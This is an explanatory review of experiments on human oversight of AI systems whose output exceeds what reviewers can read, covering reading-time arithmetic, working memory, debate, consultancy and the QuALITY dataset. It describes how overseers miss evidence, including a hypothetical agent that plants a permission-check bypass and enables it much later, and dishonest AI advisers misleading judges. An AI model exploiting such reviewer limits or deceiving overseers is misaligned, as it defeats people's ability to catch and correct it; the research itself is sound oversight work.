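# Human oversight of systems that process far more information than the overseer

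## How much more a system reads than the person overseeing it

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person, the overseer, judges whether the system's output or conduct is acceptable. Overseers once had little to read, as when a rater read two paragraphs from a language model and picked the better one. Language models now read whole code repositories at a time. AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps toward a goal, can work for days and produce millions of words, while people read no faster than before.

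Researchers reproduce this gap on a small scale in restricted-context experiments. They show the overseer less than the system has seen, usually add some form of help, and count how often the overseer judges correctly. "Context" here means all the material a reader, human or AI, has available while answering.

### What overseers' judgments are for

Developers train models partly by having people rate or compare the models' answers. Training makes a model more likely to produce what raters approved, so the model also learns mistakes that raters make consistently. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention and flawed reasoning among the suspected sources of such mistakes. Its example is a model that writes code for raters who cannot tell just from reading the code whether it will run.

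Evaluators also rely on human judgment when they test a finished model. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transect*, a paper on software for analysing agent records, that a final score does not show abandoned strategies, recoveries from error or attempts to game the test. To find these, somebody has to look at the agent trace, the record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and actions during the task.

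Finally, people approve or block the actions of deployed systems. AISI expects automated filters to sort suspicious actions first, and a human to confirm the findings before anyone takes a step with serious consequences in response. It also expects this job to be awkward, because the reviewer may see a stream of records that are nearly all fine and must stay alert for the rare one that is not.

Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Definitions differ in emphasis. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ask for supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, which attributes the difficulty to the system's superior ability. AISI speaks of behaviour "beyond humans' ability to efficiently judge". Because of the word "efficiently",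 this could include a system that is no cleverer than its overseer but produces more than the overseer has time to read.

### The arithmetic of reading

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. The average is lower than the 300 that textbooks had long repeated, and people reading in a second language are slower.

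A language model reads and writes in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its own answer. All four of the latest models in Anthropic's *Models overview* have windows of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) has one of up to a million. Windows are still growing. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announced a model with a window of four million tokens.

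A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take roughly 52 hours to read without a break at 238 words per minute. The ratio of words to tokens depends on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a million tokens is only about 555,000 words under the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, which reduces the reading time to 39 hours. The table gives both versions, counting 40 hours to a working week and 2,000 to a working year.

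| Amount of text | Reading time at 750,000 words per million tokens | Reading time at 555,000 words per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 52 hours | 39 hours |
| 4 million tokens | 210 hours | 155 hours |
| 13 million tokens | 683 hours (17 working weeks) | 505 hours (13 working weeks) |
| 1 billion tokens | 52,500 hours (26 working years) | 38,900 hours (19 working years) |

The row for 13 million tokens corresponds to a single run that Pilditch and colleagues analysed, in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 received a machine learning research brief and had to deliver a finished paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent had delegated to sub-agents. Opus 4.7 uses the newer tokenizer, so the right-hand column applies, and a person reading full-time would need about three months to get through this one attempt at the task.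 Other evaluations run to billions of tokens. For comparison, Subquadratic reports that its model begins to answer about ten seconds after receiving a million tokens.

Skimming helps less than one might hope. Brysbaert describes a scheme by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, who put skimming at 450 words a minute and scanning for particular words at 650. Scanning 750,000 words would still take an overseer about 19 hours, and would show only whether the particular words occurred. Carver put reading for a multiple-choice test, which is closer to what an overseer does, at 200 words a minute. Claims of reading more than 1,000 words a minute don't hold up, because comprehension drops sharply at that speed.

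These hours are rough estimates. Much of an agent trace is code and tool output, which people don't read the way they read prose, and repetitive stretches go quickly. But reading is only part of checking. The agent in the run above cited 46 works in its paper, and Pilditch and colleagues could not confirm 18 of them in three scholarly registries. A missing entry does not prove that the agent invented the reference, and reading the paper more closely would not settle the question, so a careful overseer would have to look into each of the 18 separately.

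### Reading everything and holding it together

Even if the overseer had the three months, another limit would remain. Understanding a long record means relating its parts to one another, and people can keep very little in mind at once.

The psychologist George Miller suggested in the 1950s that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Nelson Cowan later revised this to about four chunks, where a chunk is a group of items that the person recognises as one thing. The twelve digits 911 007 101 123 form only four chunks for a reader who knows the groups. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* collects evidence that capacity also varies with the material, from around eight digits or six concrete words to only one or two shaded cubes. When experimenters stop people from silently rehearsing a list, recall falls to about three chunks, according to *Colors, characters, locations,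 and shapes*. Psychologists still argue over how to define and measure the capacity, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains, though few doubt that it is small.

These results concern short lists recalled within seconds. They do not translate into a number of facts that a reviewer can handle, because a reviewer has notes, a search function and long-term memory. Chunking also matters, because an engineer who knows a program well can probably treat a whole component as one unit, where a newcomer sees forty separate functions. AISI warns that people who audit AI-written code may often be newcomers to it.

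The overseer's limited memory becomes a problem when pieces of evidence are far apart. For example, early in a trace, an agent might write a function that skips a permission check whenever a certain setting is on, then turn that setting on nine hundred pages later, apparently for a test. Either step looks harmless on its own. The overseer will notice the problem only if they remember the function when they reach the setting change, perhaps weeks after reading about it. Pilditch and colleagues describe a "human attention bottleneck" that includes both this need to connect distant events in a transcript and the scarcity of reviewers who know the subject.

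More staff would ease the reading limit, since twenty people could divide 505 hours into about 25 hours each. But different people might then read the function and the setting, and neither would have any reason to raise an alarm. Overseers need a different kind of aid for memory, such as an index, a timeline or a summary, and any such aid leaves things out.

Some facts about a record can't be found on any single page of it. In the research run, a language model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs by activity, and it labelled only two as forming hypotheses, which is strikingly few for an agent that was supposed to be doing science. Pilditch and colleagues treat this as weak evidence, because the labelling model had to choose one main activity per output and may have overlooked hypotheses that the agent formed in passing.

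AI systems have a similar problem. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and states that accuracy and recall get worse as it fills. When a conversation outgrows the window, software can replace the older part with a summary. This happened eight times to the main agent in the research run, and most of the work was delegated, so it is unlikely that any one model ever had the whole run in its window. So although the system reads far more than its overseer, its advantage in understanding the whole is less clear.

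### The price of a judgment

If overseers mostly lack time, then the quality of oversight depends partly on money. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, makes this case in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). He focuses on an AI that takes a great many actions. People could eventually understand any one of them, but they lack the time and money to investigate them all. Shlegeris thinks this situation is more central than the one usually discussed, in which a very powerful AI's actions have subtle properties that no human could understand, though he accepts that such actions are part of the problem. On his view, a good oversight method reduces the human time needed to reach a judgment of a given quality.

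In an example from the discussion beneath the essay, an AI has to fix a bug. It writes code, runs tests and submits the change. A human must then rate the work and decide whether it is harmful, for instance because it opens a security hole. The reviewer needs to understand the change's purpose, the tests and some of the surrounding program, but can rate the fix without knowing the best possible one.

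Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and the company pays for 100 hours of review a day. Split evenly, that gives each action 36 seconds, enough to read about 140 words. If an action takes four hours to understand properly, reviewers can examine only 25 of them, or one in 400. They could understand any one of the 10,000 given enough time, but nearly all of them go through with at most a glance.

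If large models learn more from each training example, Shlegeris suggests, developers might do best to collect far fewer judgments and spend far more on each, so today's quick ratings may be a bad guide to future practice. Delay is a separate problem from labour costs, because an agent waiting for approval sits idle however little the reviewer is paid. Researchers should also expect to be able to judge a few cases carefully themselves, though slowly and at some expense, and experiments can use those judgments as the standard for scoring cheaper methods.

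Some actions, by contrast, could be so subtle that examining one would cost more than the AI project's entire budget. Shlegeris grants that for such an action, "too expensive" and "impossible" amount to the same thing. A similar problem has already appeared on a small scale in early tests of debate, a method in which two advisers argue for opposing answers and the overseer decides between them. AISI notes that dishonest debaters could win with arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

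The argument depends on how much of real oversight is affordable, and Shlegeris offers a judgment of plausibility on that question, without measurements. The argument is stated for early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. For those, it seems reasonable that a project's whole budget would be enough to expose a dangerous action. The argument applies less as a system's abilities move further beyond human ones.

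### Creating the gap in order to measure it

It is difficult to measure how well people oversee the most advanced systems. To find out how often an overseer is right, an experimenter needs to know the correct answers, and nobody knows them when nobody can check the system's work. The experimenter then cannot distinguish an overseer who approves flawed work from one who approves sound work. Weaker systems pose a different problem. Bowman and colleagues observed in 2022 that elaborate oversight methods were often unnecessary and cumbersome for the models of the day.

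In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a middle approach called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts supervise the model, and experts score the result.

Bowman and colleagues illustrate the idea with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model such as GPT-3 was trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The test is whether people without medical training can get it to give only appropriate advice. They may question the model freely, compare its answers and retrain it, but they may not consult clinicians or medical texts. Clinicians take part only at the end of each round, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

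The ban on expert help makes the exercise informative because overseers of a system that surpasses every expert will have nobody to ask. The non-experts must decide for themselves when the model has become reliable before finding out whether they were right. Researchers can revise the method and repeat the round as often as they need. The aim is a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without expert correction.

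In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design by letting participants only talk to the model, not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key instead of experts. An answer key is cheap and quick, but it doesn't directly measure how well an expert would have done with the same model.

They also used two kinds of question, which made participants non-experts in different ways. Some questions came from specialised exams in subjects the participants didn't know well. The others came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words. Any fluent, college-educated adult can answer these after reading the text carefully for 15 to 30 minutes, but the experimenters allowed only five minutes. At the average reading speed for fiction, 260 words a minute, that is enough time to read about a quarter of the text.

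With QuALITY, a non-expert can become an expert by reading for twenty minutes. This reproduces the situation Shlegeris describes at a small scale, where the right answer is known and the experimenter controls what context is missing. The scale is far smaller than that of the 13-million-token run, of which a reviewer could read less than 2% in an eight-hour day.

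## Choosing what to withhold from the overseer

Restricting what overseers may see makes the system better informed than they are, but not cleverer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who proposed debate as an oversight method in *AI safety via debate*, described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". They needed a substitute because the AI systems of the time were weaker than people at most tasks. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had a different reason for withholding information. They first let a weaker model judge debates between stronger ones without hiding anything, and the debates did not improve its answers. Withholding the source makes the judge rely on the debaters, whom it could otherwise ignore.

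### Five kinds of restriction

| Restriction | Part of the real gap it imitates | What the overseer keeps | How information leaks back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit on the source | Too few hours for review | Free choice of what to read, and the context of every quote | Skimming or searching turns up the answer |
| Only quotes from the source | Material the overseer will never open | Time to think, and a transcript to reread | Quotes add up, and the question or the advisers' behaviour gives hints |
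| Only a summary | Reliance on a system's report of its own work | Time, and a rough view of the whole | A summariser who knows the question may include the answer |
| One piece per person | Review shared out among staff | Careful reading of each piece | Pieces repeat one another, and people pass on notes |
| Limits on memory | Difficulty connecting distant parts | Access to every page, at least once | Notes, rereading and handover messages |

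A time limit is easy to impose, but it may not restrict people as much as the experimenter intends. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a QuALITY story. Some judges also received arguments for two possible answers, with short extracts as evidence. Clicking on an extract scrolled the story to that passage, so judges could check whether a writer had quoted out of context.

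Most judges submitted an answer before the 90-second limit. Median times ranged from 54 to 69 seconds, depending on the help provided, and in pilot tests it made almost no difference whether the limit was 60 or 120 seconds. So something other than the time limit often kept judges from reading more. They earned 15 cents a task plus 40 cents for a correct answer, and many may have decided that more reading wasn't worth the effort. Anyone who uses a time limit should record how long people take.

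Hiding the source gives the experimenter firmer control. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) showed judges only the passages of a story that the advisers chose to quote. Software highlighted quotes that matched the story word for word. Judges need some such guarantee because, as Irving and colleagues put it, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin stays covered. But verification covers only the quoted words, and a judge who can't open the story can't see what surrounds them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists the judges' complete lack of access among the possible reasons debate helped in this experiment and not in the timed one.

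Information still gets through. When Khan and colleagues gave people only a question and two possible answers, they chose correctly 60% of the time, so the wording alone was worth something. Michael and colleagues closed several other leaks:

- They used science fiction, so that general knowledge would not help.
- They let each person judge only one question per story, because quotes from one session could give away the answer in the next.
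- They held back each statement until both advisers had finished, because the dishonest adviser often took longer to write.

Machine judges need a further check, since they may have met a published story in training.

Some users of AI agents already rely on summaries, skimming them and checking only the visible result, according to interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Because a summary restates the source in other words, an overseer who sees only the summary cannot tell which sentences are faithful. In a test by Khan and colleagues with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was highest when advisers could quote but not argue. It fell when they could argue but not quote, because those defending a wrong answer could lie more easily. A summary without quotes probably has the same weakness.

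If the summary is meant to imitate an agent's routine report, the experimenter should also have it written before choosing the test questions. A summariser who has seen a question may slip in the answer or deliberately leave it out.

Giving each person one piece draws on factored cognition, which *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes as breaking a difficult task into subtasks that a person can solve in a manageable time. The group may read every page, but no member reads them all. The restriction is weaker if the pieces overlap in content, as when a story's last chapter retells the first. If people may message one another, the limit on message length is also part of the restriction, and the experimenter should set it deliberately.

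### Calculating the dose

The dose is the amount of the source that reaches the overseer. For quotes, the largest possible dose per round is

number of advisers × characters each may quote ÷ characters in the source.

In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, two advisers could each quote 250 characters a round from stories that averaged 27,700 characters. Together they could show the judge up to 1.8% of an average-length story in one round, 18% in ten, and all of it in 56.

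To keep sessions short, the experimenters deducted 0.05 points from the judge's score for every extra round. Before deductions, a judge who finished certain of the right answer scored 0, and one who remained at fifty-fifty scored −1. Twenty extra rounds would cancel the whole gain from moving from fifty-fifty to certainty, so judges had good reason to stop long before they had read the story.

Judges saw much less quoted text than the maximum allowed. The table below multiplies the average amount of new quoted text per round by the average number of rounds. It includes the comparison condition, consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. The consultant could quote 500 characters a round, which matched the maximum in debate. The AI advisers were copies of GPT-4.

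| Condition | New quoted characters per round | Rounds | Total characters | Share of the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human advisers | 362 | 2.7 | about 980 | 3.5% |
| Consultancy, human adviser | 402 | 4.0 | about 1,610 | 5.8% |
| Debate, AI advisers | 127 | 3.8 | about 480 | 1.7% |
| Consultancy, AI adviser | 169 | 4.2 | about 710 | 2.6% |

A measure of how much text the judge has seen should count only new text. In the AI debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotes, so including it would have overstated the amount.

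A cap on the length of the whole transcript also limits how much of the source the overseer can see. Khan and colleagues capped transcripts at 900 words, for stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,250 words. Even a transcript made up entirely of quotes would have revealed only about 17% of a story of that length.

Under a time limit, the share of the source an overseer can read is reading speed multiplied by time, divided by the source's length. At 260 words a minute, the average for fiction, an overseer can read 390 words in 90 seconds, or 8% of a 5,000-word story. But judges also have to read the help in that time. In the timed experiment, each of the two arguments could run to 500 characters and came with an average of 2.4 extracts of up to 250 characters each. At full length, the arguments and extracts total 2,200 characters, or about 400 words, which would take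 the entire 90 seconds to read. Because longer help can leave less time for the source in a timed test, an experimenter who finds that such help failed should check whether people had time to use it.

A percentage alone can mislead when sources differ greatly in length. The judges of human debates saw 3.5% of a story, or about 180 words. The same share of the 13-million-token research run described earlier is 455,000 tokens, or about 250,000 words at the 555,000 words per million tokens for that run's model. Reading that much would take about 18 hours at 238 words a minute. It therefore helps to report how much the overseer sees as a number of words as well as a percentage.

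Counting quotes also misses what the overseer can infer from an adviser's silence. Irving and colleagues built a website for a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who does not see it. Each of them may reveal one pixel per game. Suppose Alice claims that a certain pixel is green. If that is false, Bob can win by revealing the pixel, so if he doesn't, the judge can conclude that it is green without seeing it.

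The researchers played this game only informally, and found it very hard to lie successfully. According to OpenAI's article accompanying the paper, *AI safety via debate* (2018), they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to make the game fair to the liar. In an experiment with written debates, a judge could draw similar conclusions whenever an adviser leaves a claim unchallenged, though the adviser may have overlooked it.

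### Who chooses what the overseer sees

Two overseers who see the same amount of material can learn very different amounts from it, depending on who chose it. In an early demonstration with a machine as the judge, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few of their pixels. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six randomly chosen non-black pixels, and 48.2% of the time when shown four.

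The experimenters then let two programs choose the pixels. Both could see the whole image, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The honest program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, which it had to name in advance. The judge decided which of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. The honest program won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and on 85.2% with four, even though its opponent chose half of the pixels to mislead the judge. OpenAI suggested that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly demonstrate the truth than pixels that convincingly demonstrate a lie.

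The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% partly reflects an easier question, because the judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels but between only two in the debate. The experimenters partly compensated by crediting the honest program with a win on an image only if it beat all nine possible lies. They also ran a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. The judge then had to choose among all ten digits, and its accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. In this fairer comparison, the judge was about as accurate with four pixels chosen by the two opponents as with six random ones.

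These figures describe nearly ideal play against a machine. The programs had direct access to the judge and could try thousands of continuations before each move, which no adviser can do with a person.

The rules about what advisers may show also affected the outcome. The programs could reveal only non-black pixels, and successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. A lying program could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, because the honest program could not point to the empty space where an 8 would have ink. Quotes have a similar limitation, since a passage seldom shows that something never happened. In 26% of the wrong verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined from their debates, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes.

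With a text, the experimenter can choose which pages to withhold at random, or let the overseer or an adviser choose. Nobody can steer a random sample, but a small one will usually miss a rare flaw. If the overseer reads a random 2% of the pages, they have a 2% chance of seeing a flaw that is visible on a single page. If they must read two particular pages to see the flaw, the chance falls to about 0.04%, or one in 2,500. They would almost certainly not see both the permission check and the setting in the earlier example.

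Overseers who search for themselves don't depend on an adviser's honesty, but they need some idea of what to look for. Someone who already suspects the permission check can find it in seconds. An adviser who has read everything knows where the relevant passages are, but may have reasons not to mention them, and in consultancy nobody else can. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

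In the same experiment, judges of human debates saw 3.5% of the story and were right 84% of the time, while judges of human consultancies saw 5.8% and were right 74% of the time. Better selection may not fully explain the difference, because debates also contain rebuttals, and judges decided when to stop, so those who were struggling may have asked for more quotes. Khan and colleagues gave both conditions the same maximum length, and judges were still more accurate with debate. Selection was a weak point even in debates, since the honest adviser had chosen quotes poorly in 67% of those that ended in a wrong verdict.

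A cleaner test would show every judge the same number of quoted characters and vary only how the passages are chosen. One group would see random passages, a second would search for its own, a third would see passages chosen by one adviser, and a fourth would see passages chosen by two opposing advisers. No group would see any arguments.

### Limiting memory

The experiments with hidden sources required judges to remember little. Sessions in the study by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, and a panel beside the transcript listed the quotes in the order they appear in the story. Judges could reread all of it before deciding. In real oversight, by contrast, a reviewer can have every page available and still fail to connect two of them.

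A study of code review shows that having access to information and being able to hold it in memory are separate problems. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli asked 50 software developers, nearly all of them professionals, to review changes to a program that contained planted defects. The developers could see all of the changes. The experimenters also measured the working memory of 45 of them, using a test that alternates between memorising items and processing information. Developers with a larger capacity tended to find more of the defects that require combining knowledge of several parts of the code, but the association almost disappeared for other defects. This is the pattern one would expect if memory limits a reviewer mainly when the evidence is spread out, although the association was moderate,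 other factors influenced it, and the study did not concern AI-written code.

There appears to be no published experiment that limits people's working memory while they oversee an AI system and counts the errors they catch. *Effects of Uncertainty and Cognitive Load on User Trust* (Zhou, Arshad and colleagues, 2017) comes fairly close. Its 42 participants planned water pipe inspections using predictive models and a simulated assistant that recommended a decision. During each task they remembered three, five, seven or nine random digits. When the two models' uncertainty ranges overlapped, participants trusted the assistant less with nine digits in mind than with three. However, the experimenters measured participants' trust, not the errors they caught, and lower trust is an improvement only if the recommendation is bad.

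Newer studies also focus on trust. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider time pressure along with mental load in *Unveiling users' algorithm trust*. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how load changes the way people update their trust. These questions are different from whether an overseer notices a mistake.

Two other papers deal with operators who are doing several things at once. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes a test of a workstation for people who assist automated vehicles remotely. To simulate busy periods, the experimenters played a digit every five seconds, and the operator had to say whether it matched the one a set number of steps earlier. In *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose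 estimating the mental load of submarine crews from signals such as depth, nearby vessels and recent manoeuvres. The system would then send fewer low-value security alerts to a crew member under heavy load. They present the link between estimated load and worse review as a hypothesis that needs testing.

Increasing judges' workload could change which oversight aids appear to work. *Supporting dynamic change detection* reports on a tool that helped people notice changes on a display when they had nothing else to do, but became ineffective when they had several tasks at once. Researchers could miss such a failure if they test an aid only on judges who have no other tasks.

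Remembering digits mostly imitates distraction, though. It occupies memory for a few minutes, whereas the reviewer of a long record has to connect things they read hours or weeks apart. Rules against taking notes and scrolling back imitate that difficulty more closely. Reading researchers have used an extreme version, in which a row of x's replaces each word as soon as the reader's eyes move past it. *Processing Information During Regressions* recounts that this lowered comprehension even for unambiguous sentences.

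*Regressions during Reading* gives two explanations for why people look back at earlier text. They may need to reinterpret something they misunderstood, or looking back may give them more time to think. A rule against scrolling back could therefore reduce thinking time as well as access to earlier pages. To avoid confusing the two effects, the experimenter can let people stay on each page as long as they like.

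Handing the work to a new person withholds more, because the newcomer knows only what the predecessor passed on. This resembles a change of shift during a long review, or software replacing the older part of an AI agent's context with a summary. The newcomer learns about the earlier pages mainly from the handover note, so the note's maximum length controls how much is withheld.

To check that a restriction affects memory, an experimenter could give all participants the same pages and the same amount of time, but let only half of them take notes and scroll back. Some planted flaws would be visible on a single page, and others would show only when the reader combines two distant pages. If the restriction works as intended, the restricted group should miss many more of the two-page flaws and only slightly more of the single-page ones. If the increase is similar for both kinds, the restriction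 has probably just made the task harder overall.

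## Choosing questions, comparison groups and scoring

To measure how much a restriction lowers an overseer's accuracy, and how much some form of help restores it, an experimenter needs questions that people who read the whole source get right and people with little access to it usually get wrong. Most researchers in this field have taken such questions from QuALITY, so the way that dataset was built affects nearly all of their results.

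### How QuALITY came about

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY* to test whether language models could understand long texts, at a time when most models could process only a few hundred words. They needed questions that nobody could answer by searching for a phrase.

Twenty-two hired writers wrote the questions. Most had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text, which was 1,500 to 6,000 words long, and each wrote ten questions about it with four possible answers per question. About three quarters of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books. Most of these stories are science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest of the texts are magazine articles and other non-fiction.

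Five people then answered each question under a time limit. They could study the question and the options for as long as they liked before revealing the text. They then had 40 seconds to skim it or search for keywords, and five more to choose an answer after it disappeared. Another three or five people read the whole text without a time limit and answered the same question. They also said whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader needed to answer it, and which wrong option was most tempting.

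The official answer is the majority choice among the untimed readers and the writer. Pang and colleagues dropped questions that had no majority answer or that most untimed readers found unclear, which left 6,737 of 7,620. They classed a question as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong, and 3,360 questions, almost exactly half, were hard. Writers earned $12.50 per text and another $1.20 for every clear question that the timed readers got wrong, which gave them a financial incentive to write questions that readers couldn't answer by searching the text.

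The hard questions therefore suit oversight experiments well, especially those about fiction, where general knowledge is of little use.

"Hard" here means hard to answer in 40 seconds, though, and a hard question doesn't always require much of the text. The untimed readers thought a hard question needed at least a third of the text in 26% of their ratings, compared with 22% for easy questions. In about 19% of ratings for hard questions, they thought a sentence or two was enough. An adviser can settle such a question with one quote. Michael and colleagues left out questions of this type, and Khan and colleagues set a similar minimum for how much of the text a question required.

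The label also depends on the timed readers' skill and luck. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching, so later questions were labeled hard only if more skilled readers missed them. And if each of five readers has an even chance of answering a question correctly, a majority will get it wrong half the time by luck alone. A new group with 45 seconds per question would therefore probably do better on the hard subset than the original group did. Experimenters should measure how well their own restricted participants do instead of relying on the label.

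### Two options, fresh stories and AI judges

Debate needs one answer for each adviser to defend, so researchers cut the four options to two. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both kept the correct answer and the wrong answer that untimed readers had most often called tempting. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, chose the wrong answer at random. A random wrong answer is easier to reject, so their accuracy results aren't directly comparable with those of the other two studies. Some questions stop making sense with two options, for instance when one is "all of the above". Khan and colleagues checked every question by hand before giving it to people.

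Tempting wrong answers also make AI advisers less likely to concede. Developers train these models to be honest, so a model that has to defend a plainly false answer often concedes, which reveals the correct answer to the judge without any real debate. Khan and colleagues found that this rarely happened with QuALITY, because a long story usually contains some quotes that seem to support the tempting answer.

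Limiting each human judge to one question per story uses up material quickly. Khan and colleagues applied this rule along with other filters, which left 200 questions for human judges, and kept 47 of those for the main test. Among other things, the filters required that every untimed reader answered correctly and considered the question clear, and that fewer than half of the timed readers answered correctly.

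Experimenters can reuse questions with AI judges, which retain nothing from earlier sessions. But Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4's training data probably included the stories. This does no harm if the model is an adviser, because advisers receive the full story anyway, but a judge trained on the story can answer without relying on the debate. The training data may also include the answers, because Pang and colleagues withheld them only for the test portion of QuALITY, and both debate experiments drew their questions from the other portions.

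To check whether an AI judge already knows a story, researchers can give it only the question and the two options. When Khan and colleagues did this, AI judges chose correctly 48% of the time, about what guessing would give. This is reassuring, but a model might recognise a story only after seeing quotes from it. A stricter check would show the judge some quotes without any arguments and ask what happens next in the story. Researchers would have to repeat such checks for each new model, or use unpublished stories.

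Finally, experimenters score judgments on QuALITY against a ground truth that is only what a few careful readers agreed on. Michael and colleagues told judges to look for the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. They found that in 13% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the question rested on a false assumption or the official answer was plainly wrong, so even a perfect reader would lose some points on such questions.

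### Floor, ceiling and the share of the gap

An accuracy of 88% means little until one knows how well people do without help and how well they could have done. The floor is the accuracy of overseers who have neither the source nor any help. The ceiling is the accuracy of people with full access to the source. The share of the gap recovered is

(assisted accuracy − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

A share of 0 means the help made no difference, and a share of 1 means it was as good as reading the source.

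Khan and colleagues reported a floor of 60% for human judges, who scored 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. They did not measure a human ceiling, so they used 89%, a figure from Pang and colleagues. The table shows how the shares change with the choice of ceiling.

| Ceiling | Share recovered with consultancy | Share recovered with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 18 ÷ 29 = 0.62 | 28 ÷ 29 = 0.97 |
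| 92.5% | 18 ÷ 32.5 = 0.55 | 28 ÷ 32.5 = 0.86 |
| 100% | 18 ÷ 40 = 0.45 | 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70 |

For the same set of decisions by the judges, debate looks almost as good as reading the story if the ceiling is 89%, but leaves nearly a third of the gap open if the ceiling is 100%.

It is hard to say which ceiling is right. Pang and colleagues had three new people read each of 20 texts and answer the questions. The majority answer was correct on 89.1% of hard questions. That figure may be too high for an individual, because a majority of three usually does better than one reader. But Khan and colleagues regard 89% as a lower bound, because these readers chose among four options instead of two and their questions had not passed the stricter filters that Khan and colleagues applied. Michael and colleagues estimated the 92.5% in the table for their own filtered questions. They asked the advisers, who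 had read the story, whether the official answer was correct, and counted each disputable answer as half right.

Debate recovered about 1.6 times as much of the gap as consultancy whatever the ceiling is, because the ceiling cancels out when one share is divided by the other. The claim that debate recovered nearly all of the gap does depend on the borrowed ceiling.

The floor affects how much better debate looks than consultancy. Khan and colleagues measured it on 24 questions outside the 47 in the main test. They collected 480 judgments, which is plenty for those 24 questions, but the other 47 may have been easier or harder to guess. Debate recovered 1.8 times as much as consultancy if the floor for the test questions was 65%, and 1.4 times as much if it was 55%.

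It would be better to measure the floor and the ceiling on the test questions themselves, with people from the same pool as the judges. Having five people read the story for each of 47 questions, at 25 minutes a story, would take about 98 hours, while Khan and colleagues' judges spent more than a thousand hours on the whole study. Nobody who had read a story could later judge a debate about it, so the experimenter would have to rotate people between roles. Both measurements are easy with AI judges. Kenton and colleagues asked each judge the question without the article and again with it.

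Researchers should also publish the three accuracies behind any share, because when the floor and the ceiling are close together, a small error in accuracy causes a large error in the share. With a floor of 75% and a ceiling of 85%, a change of one percentage point in assisted accuracy changes the share by 0.1.

### Choosing what to compare

Comparing a form of help with the floor shows whether it is useful, but not which part of it matters. To find that out, the experimenter needs a group whose conditions differ from those of the helped group in only one respect. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to isolate the effect of having an opponent, so they gave it the same text limits per round and the same even odds as debate.

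Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. An ordinary AI assistant would probably argue for the right answer much more than half the time. They would find the results more persuasive if judges who saw a debate did much better than judges who answered alone without the article, and especially if they did as well as judges who had read it.

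Consultancy also raises a small scoring problem. If exactly half of a judge's consultants were dishonest, a judge who had already met several honest ones could infer that the next was probably lying. Khan and colleagues therefore decided at random each time whether the consultant would be honest. By chance, some judges then met more honest consultants than others. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 60% with dishonest ones. The fair score is 75%, but if six of the judge's ten consultants were honest, the raw score would be 78%. Khan and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the two accuracies separately and averaging them.

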